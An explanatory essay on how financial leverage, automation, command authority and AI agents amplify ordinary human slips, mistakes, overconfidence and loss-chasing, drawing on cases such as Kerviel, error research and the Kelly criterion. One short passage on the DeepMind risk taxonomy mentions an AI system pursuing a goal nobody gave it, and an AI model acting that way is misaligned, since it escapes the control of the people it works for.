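# How leverage turns ordinary human decision errors into large-scale disasters

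## What is leverage, and which errors count as ordinary?

Leverage, in the wide sense, is how much a person's decision moves compared with what they could move with their own money and labour. Most decisions have very little of it. Suppose someone with savings of €10,000 feels sure that shares are about to rise, puts all of it into a fund that tracks the stock market, and sells after a fall of 13%. The misjudgement costs them €1,300 and has no further consequences. In January 2008 Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, made the same bet with €49 billion. He built the position in under three weeks, according to *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's internal inspectors. The bank lost €6.4 billion, also about 13%, closing the position.

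Kerviel earned a fixed salary of €48,500 a year. His position was one and a half times the bank's entire capital, according to Société Générale's *Kerviel case* (2016), and it put the bank at risk of collapse. Unlike the saver, he also lied to hide what he was doing, which complicates the comparison, but his reading of the market was no worse than the saver's.

A loss of billions can start with an ordinary error. The British psychologist James Reason calls the assumption that an error's causes must be as large as its effects a "false symmetry". In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* he compares switching on the kettle instead of the toaster with moving the wrong control in a nuclear power plant, as an operator did at Chernobyl in 1986. Both are the same sort of slip, made in different surroundings. Reason adds that the operator's slip could not have blown up the reactor by itself. Similarly,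 leverage lets an error grow, but it is seldom the only thing that does.

Leverage multiplies good decisions too, which is why people want it. Kerviel's hidden positions had made about €1.5 billion the year before.

### Four forms of leverage

Borrowed money is the easiest form of leverage to measure. Financial leverage is the size of a market position divided by the owner's own capital behind it, so an investor who puts in €10,000 and borrows €40,000 to buy €50,000 of shares has financial leverage of five. In futures markets, where traders fix a price today for a deal that they settle later, leverage doesn't require a loan. The trader instead deposits margin, which is cash held against the position. The glossary of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, distinguishes the initial margin, which opens the position, from the maintenance margin, the minimum for keeping it. If losses bring the account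 down to that minimum, the broker must issue a margin call, a demand to restore the deposit to its initial level. CME Group's *The Benefits of Futures Margin* puts the typical deposit at 3 to 12% of a contract's value. At those rates, the investor's €10,000 could support a position of about €83,000 to €333,000.

Financial leverage doesn't measure how much an employer's money amplifies an employee's decisions, though. Kerviel's position was only one and a half times the bank's capital, but none of that capital was his. The position was about a million times what he could have moved on his own account, if we take that to be a year's pay.

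Automated execution creates leverage without debt. If someone drops a zero from a price on a paper form, the error affects one order, but if that price feeds a program that sends thousands of orders, every order carries the error, and the program may finish before anyone checks. Automation therefore causes much of its damage by shortening the correction window, the time after an error in which someone can still stop or undo its effect.

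A third form of leverage is command over people and weapons. Generals and heads of government control things they do not own because other people carry out their orders. The extreme case is sole authority, the US president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent.

The newest form of leverage is the AI agent, an AI system that acts through tools, such as running commands or sending payments, as well as producing text. One person can now run many agents. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, the developer Oskar Groth (2026) reports that his agents made more commits (recorded changes to a program's code) in two weeks than he had made in five years. That is more than 130 times his old pace, though the number of commits is a poor measure of what the changes were worth. One agent, the orchestrator, starts the others and divides the work among them,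 so Groth doesn't hand out each job himself. Agents turned out to be able to organise the work themselves, although Mollick (2026) writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people would have to design such arrangements carefully, much as they build companies.

Human attention has not grown to match. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026), who wants large swarms outlawed, thinks that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and contrasts this with a swarm of about 10,000 that OpenAI put to work on a mathematical problem. This limit is a judgement, not a measurement, but even if people could track a hundred agents, the swarm would be about a hundred times too large.

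Several forms of leverage can act on the same error. For example, if a trader gives an agent control of an automated system that trades with borrowed money, three forms can amplify a single misjudgement.

### The kinds of ordinary error

An ordinary error is a slip, misjudgement or bias of a kind common among competent, well-meaning people. It counts as ordinary however serious its consequences are.

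Much of the safety literature still uses the definitions from Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*, and the medical course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces them. Reason defines an error as any occasion on which a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) quotes his example of a pedestrian struck down by falling space debris while crossing the road. The pedestrian fails to get across, but chance caused the failure, so it isn't an error.

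The main distinction is between errors of execution and errors of planning. Slips and lapses are errors of execution, in which the action departs from the plan, whether or not the plan was good. Reason uses "mistake" for errors of planning, in which the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong.

Hitting the wrong key is a slip, and so is writing 10 mg on a prescription when the intended dose was 1 mg. The second example comes from the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), which warns against equating "slip" with "minor" because patients die from slips. Reason became interested in the subject after a slip of his own. In the early 1970s he was making tea when his cat began howling for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. He knew both routines so well that he could do them without thinking. Slips typically occur in skilled routines like these, so practice does not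 get rid of them.

A lapse is a failure of memory, such as going out without the letter you meant to post. Reason expects forgotten steps to be the most common error, because someone can lose a step while making the plan, holding it in memory, carrying it out, or checking progress.

Mistaken beliefs produce mistakes in the strict sense. For example, during a flu epidemic, a family doctor sees a feverish child, diagnoses flu and misses meningitis. The doctor applied a good rule, which would have given the right answer on most days that winter.

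Overconfidence and loss-chasing also count as mistakes in Reason's scheme. They are worth naming separately because they affect how much a person stakes on a belief, and with leverage the loss depends on the size of the stake as well as on how wrong the belief is.

Overconfidence means being surer of one's judgements than one's record of being right warrants. Psychologists use the word more loosely. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that it covered three different things: overrating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high among other people, and holding beliefs with too much certainty. The first two can reverse, since people underrate their own performance on easy tasks and rank themselves too low on hard ones. Excess certainty is much more consistent, and this section uses "overconfidence" in that sense. To measure it, researchers ask for a number,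 such as the length of the Nile, and a range that the respondent is 90% sure contains it. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Asking the question differently changes the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but doesn't turn it into underconfidence.

Loss-chasing is taking larger risks after a loss in the hope of getting back to even. Clinicians and researchers widely treat it as a defining feature of gambling disorder, as *Winning and losing in online gambling* notes, but it also counts as an ordinary error because professionals do it too. In *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, Coval and Shumway (2005) studied proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade and found that they regularly took above-average risks in the afternoon to recover their morning losses.

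Chasing losses also differs from overconfidence. In the simulated roulette games of *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!*, players became more likely to place a high bet as a losing streak grew longer, but their confidence did not vary with the length of the streak. The researchers measured bets and confidence in separate experiments, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that people can raise their bets to win their money back without thinking the next bet is any better than the last.

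Asking people whether they meant to do something can catch a slip but not a mistake. "Did you mean to write 10 mg?" will catch the doctor's slip, but the doctor who has diagnosed flu, or the trader who is sure of the market, will truthfully answer yes to a similar question. Mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, as Reason observes, and even afterwards people may disagree about whether there was one.

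Careful people make these errors too. Reviewers judged about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance blameless, and Reason (2000) uses this figure in *Human error* to argue that the vast majority of unsafe acts are not egregious. He favours an approach to safety based on the premise that even the best organisations should expect errors. He also argues that the best people can make the worst errors, partly because they try out new techniques and partly because they often supervise others while doing several things at once. Organisations also tend to trust these people with the most leverage.

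### Deliberate harm and machines with their own goals

Someone who sets out to do damage has not made an error, however much leverage they have. An AI system that pursues a goal nobody gave it is a separate problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the first "misuse" and the second "misalignment", and adds two more groups, "mistakes", meaning those made by the AI, and "structural risks". The researchers expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well where there is no adversary.

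A person's honest mistake, carried out by an AI that works properly, does not fit neatly into that scheme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and such a mistake fits neither of the first two, since nobody meant harm and nothing malfunctioned. Google DeepMind's reassurance about testing may not apply to it either, because a test usually compares what a system did with what somebody asked for, and here the mistake is in the request.

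Many of the cases below don't fit neatly into these lists because they mix error, rule-breaking and fraud, and the text marks where they do. Reason distinguishes violations, the deliberate breaking of safety rules, from slips and mistakes. People mostly commit violations to save time or get the job done. At Chernobyl, a slip left the reactor at too low a power, and the operators then committed a violation by knowingly continuing their test. Kerviel's bet on the market was an ordinary misjudgement, but he hid his positions with fictitious trades, 947 of one type alone by the inspectors' count, and the French courts convicted him of forgery and breach of trust. Société Générale was claiming €4.9 billion from him when it published its account, so it had good reason to emphasise his lies rather than its own weak supervision. The trader who brought down Barings in 1995 also hid his losses.

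### Faithful execution and independent checks

Leverage usually puts an intermediary, such as a broker, a program, a missile crew or an agent, between the person who decides and the effect. Faithful execution means that the intermediary carries out the order as given, and the fault lies in the order. This resembles Reason's mistake, except that one party makes the bad plan and another follows it exactly. An intermediary can also faithfully execute a slip. If a prescriber writes 10 mg by accident, a pharmacist who dispenses 10 mg has followed the order exactly and may be unable to tell the slip from a deliberate choice.

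An AI system's principal is the person whose instructions it carries out. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, uses the word more broadly, counting Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on the model, and the users as Claude's principals. An instance of Claude can also direct other instances, acting as their principal. A person's error can therefore pass down through several layers, each carrying out the instructions of the one above.

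Purely faithful execution is hard to find because orders often don't specify what to do, what to do it to, or how far to go, so whoever receives them has to guess or ask. Anthropic rejects "naive instruction-following" and wants its model Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", to consider the goal behind them, and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. These are the company's aims, and they don't show how often Claude meets them. People fill gaps too. Reason's general rule is that when a mental process is incompletely specified, the mind falls back on whatever response is frequent and familiar in that setting. This is a sensible way to guess, but it fails when the situation is unusual.

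If the intermediary will not catch a bad order, someone else has to. An independent check is a review by a person or system that would not miss an error for the same reason as whoever made it. A second reviewer does not always provide one. The Institute of Medicine describes a heart procedure for which a newly hired nurse set up three drug pumps, one of them a slightly unfamiliar model. The anaesthetist usually had time to inspect the pumps, but that morning he was running late, so he glanced at them and accepted the nurse's report. During the operation, one pump let its drug flow freely, and the patient received an overdose but suffered no lasting harm. The hospital never found out whether the nurse or the device was at fault, because the tubing had been thrown away. Either way, the anaesthetist's check added very little because it relied on the nurse's own account.

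James Reason pictures an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through when the holes in many slices line up. Two checks that fail for the same reason have their holes in the same place, so the second adds almost no safety. Kerviel's manager did compare the desk's net position with its €125 million limit, and the Société Générale inspectors judged that he did this part of his job satisfactorily, but the figure he was checking already included Kerviel's fictitious trades.

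## Do people make fewer errors when more is at stake?

Leverage makes each error cost more, but the total damage also depends on how often people err. Suppose a clerk mistypes one order in 1,000 and a bad order costs €100 on average, so errors cost 10 cents per order. If the clerk then handles orders a thousand times larger and is no more careful, errors cost €100 per order. To get back to 10 cents, the clerk would have to mistype only one order in a million.

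The argument about leverage therefore depends on error rates not falling as fast as stakes rise. This is a fairly modest assumption, since if the stakes rose a thousandfold and the clerk became ten times as careful, the expected loss would still grow a hundredfold. But many people would deny it. In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler described how his colleagues liked to dismiss experiments on biased judgement by saying, "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right."

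### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether higher stakes reduce errors among 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford sums that mattered to the participants. They randomly assigned students to be offered either 130 shillings ($1.30) for a correct answer, a normal payment in such experiments, or 13,000 shillings, which was 108% of the median student's monthly income.

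The questions covered four well-known biases. One question, on base rates, was how likely a woman screened at age 40 is to have breast cancer if she tests positive. Of women screened at that age, 1% have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Most people guess far too high. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 95 of the 990 without cancer, so the answer is 8 in 103, or just under 8%.

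In a second task, participants chose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "every even-numbered card is green on the back". The third, the Cognitive Reflection Test, uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. The base-rate and card tasks each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one.

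| Task | Extra time taken at high stakes | Correct at normal stakes | Correct at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, intuitive | 28% | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The fourth bias was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Students formed a number from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes sunlight takes to reach Jupiter. With a month's income at stake, they thought for 24% longer, but the number pulled their estimates just as strongly.

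Even the one clear improvement is much smaller than the sceptics' argument requires. When stakes rose a hundredfold, errors on the Cognitive Reflection Test fell from 62% to 52%, so the money that students lost through wrong answers still rose about 84-fold. The true improvement on the intuitive problems could be as large as 18 percentage points, but the data rule out an improvement of more than 4 points on the abstract ones.

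Higher bonuses increased effort but mostly didn't improve accuracy. Enke and colleagues think people need the right way of looking at these problems, and don't find it just by spending more time on them. Across the tasks, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. An expert panel of 68 economists and students had predicted that raising the bonus from normal to very high would improve performance by about a quarter.

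People make some errors less often when they are paid to do well. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants earned for doing well. Most often, pay made no difference to average performance, but it helped in tasks where attention is enough to do well, such as clerical work and memory tasks. In one experiment, people learned pairs of digits and nouns, and recalled 55% of the nouns when a right answer earned five cents, compared with 18% when it earned one cent. The review is informal, since Camerer and Hogarth mostly used studies they already knew, but it gives a reason to expect fewer lapses, and perhaps fewer slips, when people care about the result.

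Higher stakes can cause more slips, because pressure can make people self-conscious about skilled routines. Professional basketball players, for instance, make a significantly smaller share of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season.

Extra effort can also lead people to drop a good rule. In another experiment that Camerer and Hogarth review, participants predicted which students had won honours and were given a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly stuck to the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned money for each correct answer tended to abandon it for their own judgement, and got 63%. The difference is small, but the temptation to go beyond a formula when a decision feels important is familiar.

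The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes make people more willing to admit that they don't know something. In the experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, but access to AI advice nearly stopped them from doing so. In one experiment, paying for correct answers made people rely less on the advice and answer more accurately, but did not make them more willing to say "I don't know". In another, where each question carried a conspicuous reward, money did make them more willing to say it. The AI's advice made people less willing to say it whether or not money was at stake.

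### Overconfidence among finance chiefs

Students with a bonus are a poor stand-in for the people who run large companies. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) studied finance executives directly, mostly the chief financial officers (CFOs) of American firms. In 40 quarterly surveys between June 2001 and March 2011, the executives forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each executive also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

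The range between the two figures should contain the actual return 80% of the time. Nobody can grade a single range this way, because even a sensible one will sometimes miss. But over many forecasts, the share of ranges that contain the actual return should match people's stated confidence. Researchers call this calibration.

The CFOs' 80% ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time. Returns came in below the range for 31% of forecasts and above it for 33%, so the main fault was that the ranges were too narrow, not that the CFOs were optimistic. The average range ran from a loss of 2.7% to a gain of 11.8%, a span of 14.5 percentage points. Based on returns since 1950, the span should have been about 42 points.

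The executives' forecast ranges contained 59% of returns when markets were calm, but only 23% in the more volatile half of the quarters. The executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets looked dangerous, but not nearly enough, so they were most overconfident when a wrong forecast could do the most harm.

The sample is effectively smaller than its 13,346 forecasts suggest, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return. The decade was also unusually rough for shares. Even after allowing for the overlap between forecasts, the result is more than five standard errors below 80%. To check whether CFOs were just bad at estimating, the researchers also asked them how many years $1 would take to reach $1 million if it doubled every year, which is about 20. Executives who got this badly wrong gave ranges no narrower than the others did.

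Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki repeated the exercise with chief executives in Japan and found almost the same figure, 36.3%. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the American data to 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. The forecasts were not systematically too high or too low, but the ranges were still far too narrow.

A more serious objection is that CFOs had little at stake when answering a survey and might think harder about a factory. Ben-David and colleagues partly answer this by showing that executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market did the same for the returns on their own firms' projects, and that their firms tended to invest more and carry more debt. The researchers can't tell whether the overconfidence caused the debt. If it did, financial leverage isn't randomly distributed, because people who underestimate risk borrow more.

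### Chasing losses

Loss-chasing is worse than an error that occurs regardless of the stakes, because it raises them. Someone who has lost €1 million and wants it back by evening needs a bet that can win €1 million. If that bet loses too, the next one has to be bigger. This is roughly how Nick Leeson ended up doubling his positions again and again at Barings.

The standard explanation comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually where they started. A loss hurts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so losing $20,000 feels less than twice as bad as losing $10,000.

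Garvey, Murphy and Wu (2005), in *Do Losses Linger?*, give the example of a trader who is down $10,000 and can take a bet with an equal chance of winning $10,000 or losing $15,000. The bet loses $2,500 on average. But suppose, for illustration, that pain grows with the square root of the loss. Stopping now means 100 units of pain. Betting means ending with either no loss or a $25,000 loss, which is 0 or 158 units of pain, an average of 79, so the trader bets. A trader who had accepted the earlier loss and was counting from zero again would turn the same bet down.

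At least some professionals do behave like this. Coval and Shumway's study of 426 people who traded Treasury bond futures in Chicago in 1998 found that they took above-average risks after losing mornings. Traders who were behind also bought at higher prices, and sold at lower ones, than those of a moment before. According to a digest by the CFA Institute (2005), a professional body for investment analysts, other traders recognised this and traded aggressively against them, so prices soon reversed. This correction came mostly at the expense of the traders who had made the error.

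Garvey and colleagues found the same pattern among 150 stock traders at an American securities firm. The traders paid all their own net losses, typically kept 70 to 80% of their profits, and received continuous training, yet they traded more often and in larger amounts after a losing morning. The average effect was small, under a tenth of a standard deviation, but it grew with the size of the loss. The traders most prone to this behavior also performed far worse than the rest.

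*The house money effect and local traders on the Sydney Futures Exchange* (Frino, Grant and Johnstone, 2008) found that professional traders took more risk after gains, as if playing with the casino's money, and found no significant evidence of loss aversion.

The economist Alex Imas has tried to reconcile such results, as *Closing a mental account* describes. In his experiments, people took more risk after a paper loss, which they hadn't yet settled, and less after a realised loss, when the money had left their account. This fits prospect theory, since settling a loss moves the reference point. It fits the stock traders less well, because they held a position for 13 minutes on average and so had closed most of their losing trades by lunchtime. Perhaps they only counted the day as settled when the firm gave them their results in the evening, but that is a guess.

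The best recent evidence comes from *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025), which compares what about 190,000 traders at an online broker planned with what they did. The broker required everyone who opened a position to state in advance the loss and the gain at which they would get out. Most planned to cut their losses early and let their gains run. But when prices fell, they moved the loss limit further down, and when prices rose, they sold before reaching their target.

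Experiments with 2,621 people gave the same result under more controlled conditions. Participants were offered a series of fair bets. More than 80% of those who had to state a plan chose one that would stop them sooner after losses than after gains, but people who could decide as they went along were more likely to stop after winning. Heimer and colleagues also varied whether the plan was binding. Participants accepted the first bet just as readily when they were free to abandon their limits later, and most of those who had that freedom used it. Loss-chasers often know beforehand what they ought to do, so warning them about it may not help much, and a loss limit does little if the trader can move it.

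### Selection, training and staff

All of this evidence leaves out how high stakes change who gets a job, how long they train for it, who helps them, and how much they prepare, as well as how hard they try on the day. A student who is offered a month's income to solve a probability puzzle has about an hour and nobody to ask, whereas a hospital that needs a heart surgeon hires someone who has already trained for the job.

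Camerer and Hogarth treat skill as "cognitive capital", which people build up slowly, over as much as ten years in difficult fields. A bonus can't give people that skill in the middle of an experiment, but the prospect of money surely helps persuade them to acquire it. If so, experiments with bonuses underestimate how much higher stakes reduce errors in the long run.

People can be well calibrated. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examined people who regularly put probabilities on future events. For events with a fixed date, they were very well calibrated and, if anything, slightly underconfident, leaning towards 50%. They did worse when the timing could vary, giving an average of 79% to events that they should have put at 70%. That error is still much smaller than the CFOs'.

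Boutros and colleagues found that CFOs also learn, widening their forecast ranges considerably after a return fell outside them. But a one-year forecast takes a year to check, so CFOs get much less practice than someone who makes dozens of forecasts a month. Decisions that could ruin a bank or start a war come up too rarely for anyone to learn from their own record.

There is little sign in the survey that large companies choose better-calibrated people or give them staff who correct their overconfidence. The ranges given by CFOs at firms with sales above $500 million contained the actual return 38% of the time, compared with 34% at smaller firms. Selection may even favor overconfident people. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Goel and Thakor that overconfident managers who take big risks are either fired or reach the top, while more cautious ones end up in the middle.

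The strongest argument that people make fewer errors when more is at stake is that important decisions get more staff and preparation. A second person or a checklist can catch errors that one person would miss however hard they tried. But these safeguards protect only the decisions that go through them. Moving very large sums or forces used to take many people, some of whom might object. With borrowed money, automation and AI agents, one person can do it with far fewer people involved. Kerviel's hidden trades put a large bank at risk, but he prepared them alone.

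The premise therefore holds best for loss-chasing. People take bigger risks after bigger losses, and traders did so even when they were trained and had their own money at stake. The premise also holds for overconfidence and mistakes in reasoning, unless people get years of practice with quick feedback, which the largest decisions rarely offer. It is weakest for slips and lapses in routine work. Attention reduces some of these, and an organisation that takes them seriously could reduce them a great deal. But experiments with bonuses can't settle whether it could reduce them a thousandfold to match a thousandfold rise in stakes.

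## Why can losses grow faster than the means behind them?

### A formula for expected harm

The harm to expect from errors is the product of four quantities:

expected harm = decisions × error rate × reach × share not stopped or undone in time

Reach is the damage an average error does if nobody stops it. Suppose a clerk enters 10,000 orders a year and mistypes one in 1,000, colleagues catch nine errors out of ten, and an uncorrected error costs €5,000. On average, the clerk makes ten errors a year and one gets through, so the expected harm is €5,000 a year.

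If leverage increases only the size of a firm's orders, the harm from errors grows in proportion. The firm's earnings from those orders presumably do too. Errors then take the same share of its income as before and the firm can budget for them, so this effect alone would be little reason to object to leverage.

The formula can mislead in two ways. It gives an average, so a thousand losses of €1,000 count the same as one loss of €1 million, although the single loss may bankrupt the firm. It also leaves out that a change in reach often changes the other three quantities. Sometimes this helps, since an order 100 times the usual size is easier to notice. But a very large position can be impossible to sell in time, and trying to sell it can increase the loss.

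### Ruin

An investor with financial leverage of L loses everything when the position falls by 1/L. Someone who buys €100,000 of shares with €10,000 of their own money has leverage of ten, so a 10% fall leaves just enough to repay the loan. If the shares then rise by 50%, an owner who never borrowed ends up 35% ahead, but the borrower has nothing left to invest and misses the gain, even if they correctly expected the shares to recover.

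Leverage makes even a loss that stops short of ruin hard to repair. After a fall of 9%, the unleveraged owner needs a rise of just under 10% to break even. The same fall leaves the borrower with €1,000 out of €10,000, which must grow tenfold to recover the loss.

If the shares fall by 15%, the total loss is larger than everything the borrower put in, so the borrower can't repay the whole loan and the lender loses €5,000. In *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined*, Kuszmaul (2026) calculates how much leverage can improve a gambler's odds of a large win. A gambler who makes only fair bets, which neither gain nor lose money on average, has a 1-in-1,000 chance of multiplying their money by 1,000 before going broke. With leverage of ten, the best strategy raises that chance to about 50%. In general, with leverage L, the best strategy gives a gambler a chance of roughly r^(−1/L)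 of multiplying their money by r.

A gambler can get this result by repeatedly staking ten times their current wealth on bets that nearly always win a little. If each win adds 1% to their wealth, a fair bet must carry about a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the whole stake. Multiplying their wealth by 1,000 takes about 694 wins in a row, and the chance of winning all 694 bets is about one half.

Because the bets are fair, someone else has to pay for this on average. If the gambler starts with €1,000 and fails, the lenders lose about €1 million on average. Until the failure, the gambler has an unbroken record of profits, the kind of record that would persuade someone to lend more.

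### Staking too much on a good bet

People can also lose nearly everything on bets that are in their favour. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before betting closes, though some of the results are wrong. Staking everything on every game gives the highest expected capital, but the gambler eventually goes broke because one of the results will be wrong. Kelly's gambler instead chooses the stake that makes capital grow fastest over a long series of bets.

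Edward Thorp, the mathematician who first applied this rule to card counting in blackjack, gives the example of a coin that wins 53% of the time and pays even money (*The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, 2006). The best stake is 6% of current capital on each toss, which doubles the money in about 385 tosses. If the gambler always stakes more than about 12%, the capital eventually shrinks towards zero, even though the odds favour the gambler on every toss.

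The same thing happens with borrowed money. Suppose an investment returns μ a year more than cash on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) of σ. The investor keeps financial leverage at f by continually adjusting the position. If the investment beats cash by x over a short period, the investor's capital grows by a factor of 1 + fx compared with cash. These factors multiply, so long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms. For small x, log(1 + fx) is approximately fx − f²x²/2. Over a year the first term averages μf and the second σ²f²/2, which gives

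growth above cash = μf − σ²f²/2

The first term is the benefit of a larger position, and the second is the cost of ups and downs. A gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 99% of the money. With three times the leverage, the gain and loss are each 30%, which leaves only 91%. Tripling the leverage makes this cost nine times as large.

Growth is highest where the slope, μ − σ²f, is zero, so the best leverage is f* = μ/σ². At twice that level the two terms of the growth rate cancel, and beyond it capital shrinks. Ziemba and MacLean write in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* that a gambler who bets exactly twice the Kelly amount likewise earns no more in the long run than the interest on cash.

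For an investment with μ = 6% and σ = 20%, the best leverage is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5. The last column of this table shows the median outcome, excluding interest on cash.

| Financial leverage | Average gain | Cost of ups and downs | Growth above cash | €10,000 after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 4% | €22,300 |
| 1.5 | 9% | 4.5% | 4.5% | €24,600 |
| 3 | 18% | 18% | 0% | €10,000 |
| 4.5 | 27% | 40.5% | −13.5% | €670 |

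Suppose an investor follows the formula perfectly but is overconfident about an investment whose true edge is 6%. If they believe the edge is 12%, they choose leverage of 3 and take enormous risks for no gain. If they believe it is 18%, they choose leverage of 4.5 and lose almost everything. Someone who can't borrow would invest all their money at any of these three estimates, so the same error costs them nothing.

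An investor doesn't have to be very foolish to think their edge is twice as large as it is. If annual volatility is 20%, an average return estimated from 25 years of data has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. An estimate of 12% when the true return is 6% is 1.5 standard errors too high, and about one in 15 such records would produce an overestimate at least that large. The investors who are misled this way also borrow the most. Thorp expects real estimates to be too high more often than too low, partly because people find patterns by trawling through old data, and partly because a method that works attracts others who compete its profits away.

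Underestimating volatility has a similar effect. The formula squares volatility, so someone who thinks σ is half its true value chooses four times the best leverage. The finance chiefs of the previous section gave ranges about a third as wide as they should have been. They were not sizing bets, but an investor who did so using a third of the true volatility would choose nine times the best leverage. Errors in the average return still tend to matter more. For investors who follow Kelly's rule, they are more than 30 times as costly as errors in the variance, according to earlier work by Chopra and Ziemba that Ziemba and MacLean cite.

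An investor with the right numbers might also choose leverage of 4.5 because the average result is so high. After 20 years at that level, every €10,000 invested has become €2.2 million on average, because of a few enormous winners, but only €670 for the typical investor. *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009) points out that the average across many investors keeps rising with leverage, so anyone who judges by it has a reason to borrow as much as possible.

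Ziemba and MacLean simulated 3,000 investors who started with $1,000 and held US shares for 40 years. Those who kept 80% of their wealth in shares ended with $31,000 on average, and all but four made money. With leverage of 2.4, the average rose to $896,000, but more than a third of the investors lost money, and some ended up deep in debt.

Kelly's rule isn't right for everyone, and even its advocates write about its drawbacks. *Good and Bad Properties of the Kelly Criterion* (MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba, 2011) is one example. The economist Paul Samuelson objected for decades that fast growth is only one of the things a reasonable person might want, and Ziemba accepts the point in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016). He also simulates a gambler who follows the rule through 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. In the worst of 1,000 runs, the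 gambler turns $1,000 into $18.

That is an argument for borrowing less than the rule recommends, but Kelly also described a case for staking more. If a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return, because a loss this week doesn't shrink next week's stake. A trader who collects a bonus each year on someone else's capital is in a fairly similar position. The trader may sensibly want far more leverage than is good for the capital's owner, even if neither misjudges the market.

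### Forced selling

The growth formula assumes that investors can adjust their positions at the market price whenever they like. To bring their leverage back down after a loss, they have to sell assets, and highly leveraged investors have to sell a lot. Suppose a fund holds €100 million of bonds with €4 million of its own money, a leverage of 25. If the bonds fall by 1%, its capital drops to €3 million and its leverage rises to 33. To get back to 25, it has to sell €24 million of bonds, nearly a quarter of what it owns. With a leverage of two, it would have to sell only 1% after the same fall.

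If the fund won't sell, its lenders can use margin calls to force it to. The sales push prices down, so everyone else who holds the same bonds loses money, and some of them have to sell too. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, by Brunnermeier and Pedersen, models this process and finds that margins, which are meant to protect lenders, can destabilise a market under certain conditions.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish two loops in an earlier version of their paper. In a loss spiral, falling prices reduce the capital of traders who already hold large positions. In a margin spiral, lenders ask for larger deposits, or margins, because it has become hard to sell in the market, so traders must sell even if they haven't lost anything more. Raising the required deposit from 10% to 12%, for example, cuts the position that the same capital can support by a sixth. Margins rose like this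 in the days after the stock market crash of October 1987.

Total selling depends on how much further selling each round forces. Suppose every €1 of forced sales lowers prices enough to force another 50 cents of sales. The rounds then add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or €2 in total. If each euro forces another 90 cents, the total is €10. If it forces another euro or more, the selling continues until someone with cash steps in or the sellers have nothing left.

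In this simple model, follow-on sales are proportional to the size of the holdings and to the leverage minus one. If a fund doubles its holdings at the same leverage, follow-on sales might rise from 45 to 90 cents per euro sold. Each euro of initial sales would then lead to €10 of total selling instead of €1.82, so doubling the holdings would increase total selling more than fivefold.

Other traders can stop a spiral, but only if enough of them have money to spare and are willing to use it. When loss-chasing traders in Chicago moved prices, others bet against them and prices soon recovered. In a general crisis, many of those who would normally buy are facing margin calls themselves.

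### Speed and the correction window

An error also does more harm when people have less time to correct it. Suppose colleagues take an hour on average to notice a wrong payment, and are equally likely to notice it at any moment. If they have eight hours to reverse the payment, only about one error in 3,000 goes uncorrected (e^−8). If they have one hour, 37% do, and if they have one minute, 98% do. Cutting the time from eight hours to one minute multiplies the expected harm by almost 3,000, even if errors are no larger or more common. If the faster system also gives each error 100 times the reach, the expected harm rises almost 300,000-fold.

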